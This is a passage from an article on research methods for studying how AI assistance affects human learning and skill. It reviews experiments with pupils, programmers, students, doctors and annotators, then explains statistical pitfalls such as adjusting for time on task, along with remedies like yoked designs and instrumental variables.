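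This over-reliance remained after 20 hours of training. Everyone had trained, so the trial doesn't show whether the course reduced it. An uplift study that trains people and then tests them only on problems where the model is reliable could therefore overstate how well they would do on a more typical mix.

### Today's users or practised ones

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse two questions: how well users can do a task with AI now, and how well they would do it if they spent the few years after a model's release getting better at using it. A firm choosing software for next month only needs to give participants a short introduction like the one its staff would receive. A government worried about what a released model might eventually make possible needs an estimate for practised users, because a trial of beginners could falsely reassure it.

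Practised users are hard to study. Researchers can recruit people who already use AI heavily, but they probably kept using it because it suited them and their work, so they may gain more than the average person would after equal practice. Projecting a learning curve from a short trial is unreliable, as the power and exponential curves showed earlier. Training ordinary participants avoids both problems but takes months, and the AI may change in that time.

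A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, while the researcher's team was designing an experiment, the model it planned to use began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If such an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between the arms can still be fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some participants, people in the AI arm no longer all receive the same treatment. A company can prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to the researchers, though after six months of training the result may describe a model that few people still use.

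Another interviewee complained that AI companies' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Their main checklist covers benchmarks, in which a model answers set questions, while an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies. For benchmarks with a human comparison group, they ask developers to describe the participants, how they were recruited and how their performance was elicited. They also ask for predictions about performance in the near future. An uplift study could meet the same standard by stating how many hours of training and prior AI use each arm had, and how much better the researchers expect practised users to do.

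## What do retraining experiments show when people learn with AI and are tested without it?

Practising with an AI may also change what people can do without it. Researchers measure this with a *retraining experiment*, in which people learn or relearn a task with or without AI and then take a test, usually without it. Practice with AI left people worse at working alone in some of these experiments and better in others. The experiments also differed in what they held equal during practice, which could explain some of the disagreement.

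### What can go wrong at each step

A full retraining experiment also includes a pretest and, after a delay, a second test without AI. Pretests have the problems described earlier, and each later step can also introduce a confound.

People who practise with AI may finish sooner and so spend less time on the material. This also happens outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares the time students spent on maths word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, with the time they spent on graph-based problems, which are harder to hand over. After ChatGPT's release, time on the word problems fell by about 12% relative to the graph problems when students were unsupervised, but did not fall when they were supervised. If a group that practises with AI spends less time practising and then does worse when tested without it, the shorter practice time may explain the result.

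A fixed practice period creates the opposite imbalance, because the AI arm completes more tasks and covers more of the tested material. Suppose a quiz covers five topics, each taught by one exercise. People score 70% on topics they practised alone, 50% on topics they practised with AI, and 20% on topics they never reached. If the control arm finishes two exercises and the AI arm finishes four, the control arm averages 40% on the quiz and the AI arm 44%. On a quiz covering only the first two topics, the control arm would average 70% and the AI arm 50%.

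Taking the AI away affects only the people who had it. They lose a familiar screen, sometimes without warning, and annoyance or disorientation may make them do badly for a few minutes, even if they have learned as much as anyone else. Liu and colleagues gave their second control group a sidebar that also disappeared, to balance this loss.

The unaided test may also favour one arm because it resembles what that arm practised. People who made and fixed their own mistakes have an advantage on a test of finding faults, and people who spent the session reading have an advantage on a test of facts. A delayed test shows whether a difference lasts and gives any annoyance time to wear off. But people can study in the meantime or fail to come back, and one arm may do so more than the other.

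### Maths lessons in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's maths (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). They worked through practice problems and later took an exam without AI.

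The control group practised with the textbook and class notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave pupils hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, reports that pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control arm on the practice problems and 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice, and their exam results did not differ detectably from the control arm's.

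All three arms had the same lesson time, so shorter lessons can't explain why the pupils with GPT Base did worse. They may still have spent less of that time doing maths. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice, and a pupil who copies an answer in ten seconds can spend the next five minutes doing nothing. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that, in a lesson of fixed length, GPT Base taught these pupils less than a textbook and notes did. It is weaker evidence about whether a pupil who works just as hard on each problem learns less with the AI.

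The GPT Tutor arm helps address another confound, the loss of the chatbot before the exam. Students in this arm also practised with a chatbot and then lost it, so if the loss itself had caused the deficit in the GPT Base arm, they should have had a deficit too. However, GPT Tutor had the teachers' input as well as the instruction to give hints, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of better help.

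The 17% loss is a share of the control arm's grade, so it may sound larger than it was. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the exam gap between the two AI arms at 0.18 standard deviations. If GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the control arm, GPT Base lowered exam scores by roughly that much, which is a small effect.

### Programmers learning a new library

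Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, also report a figure of 17%, but theirs represents a much larger effect. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone could search the web. All had tried AI coding tools, and none had used Trio. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior engineers, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

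Participants did a short warm-up task without AI, then two tasks with Trio in at most 35 minutes, then a quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin originally planned five tasks, but cut them to two after noticing that the AI arm would finish more tasks and so see more of the concepts in the quiz. They rewrote the quiz to cover only the remaining two tasks. In the hypothetical five-topic example, the same change turns a 4-point lead for the AI arm into a 20-point deficit. Their result is therefore about learning per task. Programmers given a fixed afternoon to learn a library, with no set number of exercises, might show a smaller deficit or none.

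The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.738, p = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. With 26 people per group, the 95% interval for the deficit runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so it is fairly clear that the AI group did worse, but uncertain by how much.

Shorter practice is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The AI group did not finish significantly sooner (p = 0.391), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. Four of the 26 control participants ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the control group scored higher despite covering slightly less of the material. Starting ability doesn't explain much either. Six people in the control group and three in the AI group got full marks on an earlier quiz about related ideas, but the AI group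 was quicker on the warm-up task, and adjusting for warm-up time barely changes the result (*d* = 0.725).

The arms differed more in how they spent their time. People with AI spent less time actively writing code and made fewer errors, with a median of one compared with three in the control arm. The quiz gap was largest on the debugging questions, and Shen and Tamkin attribute the control arm's advantage to the errors its members had to resolve themselves. The quiz therefore partly resembled the control arm's practice. That is reasonable for a study concerned with who could catch mistakes in AI-written code, but the quiz would be the wrong test of who could get working code out of an assistant most quickly.

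Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. The four who kept asking the assistant to check and fix their code took longest, 31 minutes on average, and scored lowest, at 24%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. People chose their own approach, so the first group may have been weaker from the start. Even if both groups had spent the same number of minutes, they would not have had the same practice.

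Earlier pilots revealed two more problems with the comparison. In the first pilot, 35% of the control arm used AI anyway, and warnings reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they used screen recordings to confirm that nobody in the control arm cheated. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the control arm lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and the AI arm finished significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, which made the two arms' practice more similar. The gap in quiz scores also shrank from the pilot's *d* of 1.7, but an estimate from 20 people is too uncertain to attribute the change to the hints.

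### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result. In spring 2025, they gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. In half of the rooms, chosen at random, students could use any AI tool, including a ChatGPT account that was already open. The other students had Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so.

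Everyone took a five-question test on the topic before the learning period and a different one afterwards, both without any resources. After about a week, 97% of the students came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without resources.

| Unaided outcome | Control arm | Advantage of the AI arm | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% correct | 7.2 points | 0.28 (p = 0.021) |
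| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | 3.9 points | 0.21 (p = 0.068) |
| Essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 points | 0.24 (p = 0.083) |

Fan's review describes most of the test gain as persisting for a week. About three-quarters of it did when measured in standard deviations, but only about half when measured in percentage points. The two figures differ because scores were less spread out on the second test, so each percentage point equaled more standard deviations. Both of the later results are also compatible with no effect, but only barely.

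Contractor and Reyes designed the trial to keep study time equal between the arms. They distinguish AI's effect on how long students study from its effect on how much they learn in a given time, which they call learning productivity. They argue that many experiments mix the two by letting students stop when they like. Students in their trial could also stop early, but had little reason to, because nobody could finish the session until 50 minutes had passed and each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. The control arm studied for 32.6 minutes on average, and the AI arm for 0.2 minutes less.

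The trial's gain can therefore be attributed to how students used their time rather than how much they had. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that the trial doesn't show what would happen when students study in their own rooms and can use an AI to finish early.

The same-day gain should be discounted somewhat because students in the AI arm were more likely to break the rules during the first test. The difference was 5.6 percentage points by the supervisors' count and 9.6 by the students' own reports. When Contractor and Reyes exclude students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later by either measure, so the delayed test is cleaner evidence, although its estimate is less certain. Preparation between the sessions is unlikely to have biased the delayed result, because students did not know about the second test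 and only 5% looked up anything about their topic, with no significant difference between the arms.

The test may have favoured the AI arm because its questions were about facts. People in that arm spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing and 4 points more reading and searching, which is better preparation for factual questions. The second essay helps to check this because it tested writing, which the AI arm had practised less. That arm's essays were still rated higher, though with the same uncertainty as the delayed test.

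### Equal minutes, opposite results

The Turkish and Middlebury trials each gave their groups equal time, so matching practice time can't explain why one found harm and the other found a benefit. The pupils in Turkey were practising a procedure, and someone who copies the steps of a solution hasn't practised them. At Middlebury, much of the work was finding and understanding information, so an assistant that explains a concept immediately leaves more time for the next one. The Middlebury students were also older and more highly selected, used a later model, and mostly had experience with AI already.

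Contractor and Reyes describe the two possibilities with a simple model. A student divides her effort between research and writing, and learns from both. If she uses the AI as a tutor, each minute of research teaches her more, so she does more of it. If she lets the AI write the essay, her own work no longer improves what she hands in, so she puts less effort into both activities. Whether AI helps her learn depends on which effect is larger. Among Middlebury students who used AI, 61% used it only to help with their own work, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% used it only to do the work for them.

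A week later, the 9% of AI users who had handed the work to the AI had lost the large advantage they had shown in their essays and scored slightly below the control arm on the test. This fits the model but is weak evidence, because the group was only about six students and they had chosen how to use the AI, as had the people who asked for answers in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment.

The better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one use or the other. Contractor and Reyes found six that did so with the same AI tool, including the comparison between GPT Tutor and GPT Base. In four of them, discouraging people from handing over the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In a fifth, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the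 AI but did not improve their exam scores, which is harder to reconcile with the model.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change people's behaviour without changing the assistant. They recruited 704 people for an online experiment on fractions. Most practised with an assistant that gave general guidance unless they explicitly asked for the answer, and a control group had no AI. Between problems, some of the AI users saw a message about how much help they had been asking for and what this implied for their skills. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for an answer and multiplied their odds of success on the unaided test by 1.51. For someone with a 60% chance of getting a question right, that would raise the chance to about 69%. Awarding points for using less help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

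People with and without the message used the same assistant and lost it at the same moment, so neither the tool nor its removal can explain the difference between them. But the message may have worked partly by making people try harder on the test, as well as by giving them more practice. Similarly, Fan points out that researchers in the trials Fan reviews randomly assigned tools and instructions, but not how much of the thinking people did for themselves.

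Incentives may matter as much as the kind of task. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone $150 whatever the result. Contractor and Reyes told students to study as they normally would, and gave them a better chance of a prize if they learned more. Letting an AI do the work is more tempting under Shen and Tamkin's conditions. No experiment has yet offered some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers a bonus for quiz marks, so we can't say how much of the difference between the two studies' results is due to incentives.

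### No lasting gain is different from a loss

Some workplace experiments found that people returned to their old level once they lost access to the AI. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background used AI for data science. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the technical abilities it gave the consultants did not persist without it.

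A drop in scores when AI is removed doesn't by itself show that AI damages skill. Suppose consultants can solve 20% of a set of data problems alone, 70% with AI, and 20% again when it is removed. Their unaided skill hasn't changed. Whether AI reduced their learning depends on what the same period of practice without it would have taught them. If they would have reached 35%, AI reduced their learning by 15 percentage points. If the problems were so hard that they would have given up, AI didn't reduce their learning, and the firm got its work done. Researchers need a group that practised without AI to distinguish these cases, because comparing people's aided and unaided scores doesn't show what unaided practice would have achieved.

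The same comparison is also misleading about skill when assisted scores are high. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance with AI overestimated how well they later did alone.

Some workplace studies do find gains in later performance. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not, and another in which adults with less education kept part of their gains on a later task. The experiment with lawyers suggests that people may need some expertise before they can learn from an AI's draft.

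A finding of no difference can also come from a test that was unlikely to detect one. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 adults to do eight activities, such as crosswords, trivia and logic problems, with or without ChatGPT over four weeks. Both groups did the same number of activities, and the ChatGPT group was faster or more accurate on several. Everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test without AI before and after the four weeks, and the two groups' gains did not differ significantly.

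Benítez and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance without changing underlying ability. But eight sessions of puzzles were unlikely to improve anyone's vocabulary or general reasoning, with or without help. The test was too different from what either arm practised to show much about what each had learned. The trial was also small. With 15 people per arm, the 95% interval around a difference in scores extends about 0.7 standard deviations either side, before any gain in precision from the pretest, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one at Middlebury.

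### Essays and brain activity

Kosmyna and colleagues' essay-writing experiment is one of the most cited in this debate and gave it the term "cognitive debt". They recorded electrical activity in the brains of people writing essays, some with ChatGPT and some without. According to *PAUSE* (2026), people using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and remembered less of what they wrote. Some of these effects seemed to persist when they later wrote without it.

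Only the lingering effects concern unaided skill, and the evidence for them comes from the final session, in which people switched conditions. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that only 18 of the 54 participants remained by then. If they were split evenly, each group had nine people, and chance alone would typically put two groups of that size 0.47 standard deviations apart in ability. The 36 people missing from that session may also have differed from those who stayed.

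The switch also left the groups with unequal practice. Those who now wrote alone had used ChatGPT in the earlier sessions, so they had practised writing alone less than people who had done so from the start. They were also unused to working without ChatGPT. Their lower engagement could come from either of these, or from a lasting change in how they write. A later session would have helped by showing whether the difference disappeared after an essay or two. The groups could not have been matched on practice at writing alone, because one of them had spent the earlier sessions using ChatGPT.

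Brain connectivity also doesn't measure skill. It may be lower because someone is making less effort, and their essay may be no worse. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the findings could be interpreted more conservatively. The earlier sessions, which involved all 54 people, provide better evidence that writing with ChatGPT takes less mental effort at the time. The final session is too small and unbalanced to establish that the effort stays low afterwards.

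### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors who had used AI for months found fewer adenomas (bowel growths that can turn into cancer) in examinations without AI than they had before it was introduced. Maier and colleagues cite the study as possible evidence of lost skill, but it had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI.

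A before-and-after comparison attributes everything that changed in those months to the AI, including any change in the mix of patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor finds adenomas in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, and that her skill never varies. If half of her patients are older before the AI arrives, she finds adenomas in 30% of her patients overall. If the clinic then uses its AI mainly for older patients, so that they make up only a fifth of those she examines without it, her unaided rate falls to 24%, and she appears to have lost a fifth of her ability.

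Workload could have a similar effect. A clinic that examines more people each day has less time for each one, and hurried doctors miss more, whether or not they had used AI before. Researchers can adjust for the patients' ages and the number of examinations, but not for changes that nobody recorded. Similar clinics that never got the AI would have gone through many of the same changes, so comparing the two groups' declines would have been far more informative.

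Loss of skill is still a plausible explanation for the colonoscopy result. The doctors were doing real examinations over months, whereas most of the randomised experiments lasted about an hour and tested beginners. If experts do lose skills by relying on AI, the loss probably takes longer than most of those experiments lasted. A longer randomised trial is needed to test this, and the colonoscopy study is a good reason to run one.

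### Going back to working alone

Most of the experiments above end after one or two unaided tests and don't retrain anyone to work alone, so they don't show how long any loss of skill would last or how easily people could recover from it.

Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) come closer in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, because they had people work without AI for longer. They divided 78 professional annotators into three groups of 26 with similar average experience. Everyone marked faces for blurring in the same 24 videos. One group worked without AI, the second had a "restrained" face detector that marked only faces identified with high confidence, and the third had a "zealous" one that also marked doubtful cases. All three groups then annotated another 12 videos without AI.

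The annotators who had practised with the restrained detector did worse in this second part. Everyone had the same number of videos, but the zealous group had practised for fewer hours because their detector significantly shortened the work. If practice time alone explained the result, the zealous group should have done worse instead. Annotators who see mostly correct boxes may get used to accepting them and stop searching for faces the detector missed, while having to reject many wrong boxes may keep annotators alert. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

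The second part gave all three groups the same amount of unaided practice, so it did not test retraining. To do that, researchers would have to start with people who had all worked with AI, randomly assign some of them a period of unaided practice, and compare their recovery with the others'.

The table groups the experiments by what was equal during practice. Results differ within groups as well as between them, and the experiments also varied in tasks, participants, AI and incentives, so matching is at most one of several reasons the results disagree.

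| What was equal | Study | People | Unaided result after practice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 pupils in three arms | Lower: exam grades down 17% |
| Minutes | Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same trial | No detectable difference |
| Minutes | Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | Higher: +0.28 SD, and +0.21 SD a week later |
| Tasks, with a time limit | Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Lower: −0.74 SD |
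| Tasks | Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 667 adults online | Lower: −0.19 SD |
| Tasks | Xu and colleagues | 78 annotators in three groups | Lower after the restrained AI |
| Tasks | Benítez and colleagues | 30 adults | No detectable difference |
| Neither | Kosmyna and colleagues, final session | 18 of 54 participants | Lower engagement; skill unclear |
| Neither | Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors, before and after | Lower: fewer adenomas found |

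## Can unequal time and effort be corrected for afterwards?

Some of those experiments left one arm with less practice time, or with less of the thinking to do. An analyst who has recorded everyone's minutes may be tempted to repair the imbalance by adding them to the regression that already adjusts for the pretest:

final score = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × pretest + *d* × minutes + error

The coefficient *b* then usually doesn't measure the effect of the AI among people who worked equally long, although it appears to, because time on task is a post-treatment variable. The AI can change how long people work, but not their scores on a pretest taken before they had it. People in the two arms who spent the same time may therefore be quite different.

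### Equal minutes, unequal people

Suppose that half of each arm is able and half is less able, and that the AI halves everyone's time without changing anyone's score.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able half | 30 minutes, score 90 | 15 minutes, score 90 |
| Less able half | 60 minutes, score 60 | 30 minutes, score 60 |
| Average | 45 minutes, score 75 | 22.5 minutes, score 75 |

Both arms average 75, so a plain comparison correctly shows no effect on scores. Comparing only the people who took 30 minutes makes the AI appear to lower scores by 30 points, because those people are the more able half of the control arm, who score 90, and the less able half of the AI arm, who score 60.

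A regression that adjusts for minutes alone makes nearly the same error. Within each arm, each extra minute is associated with a score about 1.2 points lower, because slow people are weaker. The AI arm took 22.5 fewer minutes, so the regression predicts a score 27 points higher for that arm. It doesn't score higher, and the 27-point shortfall is counted as harm done by the AI.

As with the invented company's employees, the gap equals the effect of the AI plus the difference the same people would have shown without it. Here that is 0 + (60 − 90), or −30. Random assignment makes the difference without AI zero on average when whole arms are compared, but not when people are selected by how much time they spent.

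The error can also make the AI look better than it is. If the people who take longest are the diligent ones, they might take 60 minutes and score 90 without AI, while the others take 30 minutes and score 60. If the AI halves everyone's time without changing their scores, the diligent people finish in 30 minutes and still score 90. Among people who took 30 minutes, the AI then appears to add 30 points.

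METR's first trial avoided this problem by adjusting for developers' forecasts of how long each task would take, which they made before random assignment. Adjusting for the time the tasks actually took would not have been safe.

### How common and how large the error is

Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, researchers controlled for a variable the treatment could have affected, or used one to select people. In nine of those, the article's own results showed that the treatment had changed that variable.

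To test how badly this kind of correction can distort a result, researchers asked about 1,200 people to read a short biography of a Colorado judge. A random subset also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers controlled for how far participants placed her politics from their own, the estimated drop shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant. Among people who placed her politics close to their own, the news appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.

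The reversal has the same cause as the one in the invented example. Hearing about Trump made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her in that arm were more conservative than those in the control arm, who were near the political centre on average. Participants had reported their own politics before the experiment, so the news couldn't have changed those reports, but selecting people by how close they later said they felt to the judge still made the arms unequal.

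In studies without random assignment, adjusting only for earlier variables can also leave bias. For such studies, Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, allows adjusting for a later variable in two cases. The first is when a later measurement stands in for a missing earlier one, as when researchers use pupils' scores from their second year of high school because they have none from before it. The second is when the groups differ greatly in something that nobody expected the treatment to change much. In both cases, Rosenbaum advises checking how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

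A company that forgot to give a pretest could, for instance, use employees' scores from their first morning with the assistant, when they had hardly begun to use it. Time on task rarely fits either exception, because one of AI's main effects is to change how long people spend on a task.

### Logic puzzles with help at two prices

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues fixed practice time in advance but did not control effort, which leaves some uncertainty about what their experiment shows. They recruited 150 American graduates online and analysed data from 124. Participants worked on logic puzzles, each with six objects and five clues that allowed only one order. They had two attempts, and then saw the solution.

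Everyone took an opening test without AI, practised for 20 minutes, and took a final test without AI. Participants earned a small bonus for each puzzle they solved. During practice, a randomly chosen group had no help. The others could press a button that revealed the position of one object. Each press took away either 0.1 or 0.18 of the point they would earn for solving the puzzle. The helper was simulated and always right, so differences in answer quality couldn't affect the results.

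The main measure was the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute.

| Arm | People | Average requests for help | Gain from opening to final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | – | 1.95 |
| Costly AI | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The gains are in the order expected if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The average gain was 0.63 objects per minute larger with no AI than with cheap AI (*t* = 1.30). Wu and colleagues report p < 0.10 from a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 in favour of no AI to 0.3 in favour of cheap AI. Even the difference in requests between the two prices reached only p < 0.10, one-sided.

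Speed on the final test gives clearer evidence. People who had been given cheap AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those given no AI (p = 0.01) and 87 seconds for those given costly AI (p < 0.01). Accuracy hardly differed. Speed was one of several outcomes, so the result deserves some caution, but the groups were randomly assigned.

Practice had a much larger effect than the price of help. The 75 people who never asked for help improved from 2.03 to 3.86 objects per minute, or by 90.2%. This group is partly self-selected, because 33 of them could have used the AI and chose not to. The arm without AI gives a better estimate of the effect of practice, and its gain of 1.95 objects per minute is about three times the largest difference between arms. If one arm had practised much less than another, that alone could have produced a difference as large as the one found.

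The study fixed practice time at 20 minutes but not the number of puzzles. If easy access to help let people finish more puzzles, they also saw more solutions, which should have helped them on the final test. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of offering help during those 20 minutes, including any extra puzzles people finished because of it.

The exclusions slightly weaken the randomisation. Wu and colleagues removed eight people whose own account of using the AI didn't match the records. They asked only the AI arms about this, so only those arms could lose people for this reason. They also removed 14 people for leaving the screen too often, and having help available might have affected how often people left.

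### Effort that people chose

The paper's best-known claim is about effort rather than price. Wu and colleagues recorded each person's *solo share*, the fraction of time on a puzzle spent working before first asking for help (100% for anyone who never asked). They then used a statistical model to estimate whether people with a higher solo share learned more.

The model treats ability as something that researchers can't observe directly. A more able person tends to place more objects correctly and to finish sooner, but both measures also contain luck. The model uses accuracy and speed on the opening test to estimate a person's initial ability, and does the same for the final test. It describes the change between them as

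change in ability = *α*₀ + *α*₁ × initial ability + *α*₂ × solo share + error.

The model is *Bayesian*, which means it starts with a broad range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range. The result is a *credible interval*, which contains the unknown with a stated probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. One advantage is that the estimate of *α*₂ reflects uncertainty about each person's ability, whereas an ordinary regression would treat a noisy test score as exact.

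For a person with average ability and solo share, ability rose by about 0.67 on the model's scale. A solo share one standard deviation higher was associated with a further gain of 0.125 (95% credible interval 0.002 to 0.246). The number of requests for help had no detectable association with learning. Wu and colleagues conclude that independent reasoning during practice predicts learning better than how often people ask for help.

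Random assignment doesn't support a causal reading of this result, and Wu and colleagues call the coefficient an association. Someone who works hard on a puzzle before asking may also concentrate harder on the final test. Someone who is learning quickly has less reason to ask, so learning may cause independence as well as result from it. The model adjusts for initial ability but not for motivation or speed of learning. The usage groups in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment had the same weakness.

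A solo share of 100% also means different things in different arms. In the arm without AI, everyone worked alone because no help was available. In the other arms, only people who turned down help had a 100% share, and they may have been unusually confident or keen. Treating the two groups as comparable repeats the mistake of comparing everyone who took 30 minutes.

When Wu and colleagues added the price of help to the model, the interval for solo share widened to [−0.017, 0.245], which includes zero. The coefficients for the two prices were also uncertain, which they take to mean that price had no additional direct association with learning. But price can change solo share, so a model that holds solo share constant may remove part of the effect of price. A model with only price and initial ability would avoid this. Their models also differed only modestly in how well they predicted new participants'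 results.

### Setting the time in advance

Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022), citing Rosenbaum, note that comparing people with equal values of an intermediate variable, such as time spent, is valid if that variable is essentially random given the treatment and the baseline measures. Researchers can meet this condition for time by setting it themselves.

The simplest way to equalise time is to give everyone the same period. Researchers can also randomly assign periods of, say, 15, 30 or 60 minutes within each arm. The people given 30 minutes with AI are then comparable to those given 30 minutes without it, and the results show how the AI's effect changes with time. This design requires more participants, and it equalises time in the session rather than effort, because someone who finishes after 15 minutes may do no more work.

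In a *yoked design*, each participant in one arm gets the amount of time that a partner in the other arm chose to take. If an AI user practises for 22 minutes, her partner in the control arm also gets 22. Unlike a single fixed period, this preserves the range of times that people choose with AI. Researchers should pair participants at random, or at random among those with similar pretest scores.

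Yoked partners still have different experiences, because only one of them chooses when to stop. The result also depends on which partner sets the time. The table shows the result each design would give in the invented example, assuming that unfinished work earns marks in proportion to the time spent.

| Who is compared | Control average | AI average | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, working until finished | 75 | 75 | 0 |
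| Everyone, with a 30-minute limit | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Everyone, with controls yoked to equally able AI users | 37.5 | 75 | +37.5 |
| Only people who chose to take 30 minutes | 90 | 60 | −30 |

The results in the first three rows are all correct, but they estimate different effects. With a 30-minute limit, the AI helps because less able people can finish in time only with it. Yoking the controls to the AI users' times gives every control participant half the time she needs, so the AI's advantage is larger. Yoking the AI users to the controls' times instead would give an effect of zero if extra time didn't improve finished work. The last row doesn't estimate the AI's effect on anyone.

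Researchers can also yoke people on the help they receive. In the puzzle experiment, a partner could have seen the same positions as an AI user, at the same moments, but without asking for them. Comparing the two on the final test would help separate the effect of the information from the effect of choosing when to get it.

### Mediation analysis

When people have chosen their own times, researchers need assumptions to correct for the differences. *Mediation analysis* is meant to split the AI's effect into an indirect part that passes through time and a direct part that doesn't. The common version estimates the direct part with a regression that includes minutes, so it has the problem described above. In the invented example, it would give a direct effect of −27 points and an indirect effect of +27, when both are really zero. Those estimates would wrongly imply that the AI made people's work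 worse and offset the harm by reducing the time they spent.

The method works if researchers have measured everything that affects both time and score. A pretest that perfectly separated able from less able people would fully correct the example, because people of equal ability score the same in both arms. Real pretests are noisy, and motivation is harder to measure than ability. Montgomery and colleagues write that the usual assumption "essentially assumes away the possibility of unmeasured confounders". Researchers who use the method anyway can report a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how an unmeasured difference of a given strength would change the result.

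### Instrumental variables

An *instrumental variable* changes the variable of interest essentially at random and affects the outcome only through that variable. Random assignment can serve as an instrument for using AI. At Middlebury, permission to use AI raised same-day test scores by 0.28 standard deviations, and about 70% of those with permission used it. If permission did nothing for the other 30%, and nobody in the control group used AI, the effect on those who used it was 0.28/0.70 = 0.40 standard deviations.

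Assignment to AI can't serve as an instrument for practice time, because the AI may affect scores in other ways. Researchers could instead randomly offer half of each arm a bonus for practising longer. Suppose the offer lengthens practice by 10 minutes and raises later scores by 3 points. Each extra minute of practice then raises scores by 0.3 points for people who respond to such an offer. If the AI arm had practised for 20 fewer minutes, the shorter practice would account for about 6 points of any deficit in its scores. The calculation assumes that the bonus doesn't make people try harder in each minute, that nobody practises less because of it, and that the rate holds across all 20 minutes.

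The random price of help in the puzzle experiment can serve as an instrument for the number of requests only if price affects learning solely through that number. Compared with no AI, cheap AI led to 6.67 requests and a gain 0.63 objects per minute lower, which suggests a loss of about 0.09 objects per minute for each request. The comparison between the two prices suggests about 0.10. These estimates are close, but both are imprecise because the gains are. Price may also change when people ask, and Wu and colleagues argue that working alone before asking matters more than the number of requests. If they are right, price also affects learning through the timing of requests, and the calculation isn't valid.

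### Principal stratification

In *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed *principal stratification*, which groups people by the pair of values that a post-treatment variable would take with and without the treatment. Assignment can't change which group someone belongs to, so the difference between the arms within a group is a causal effect.

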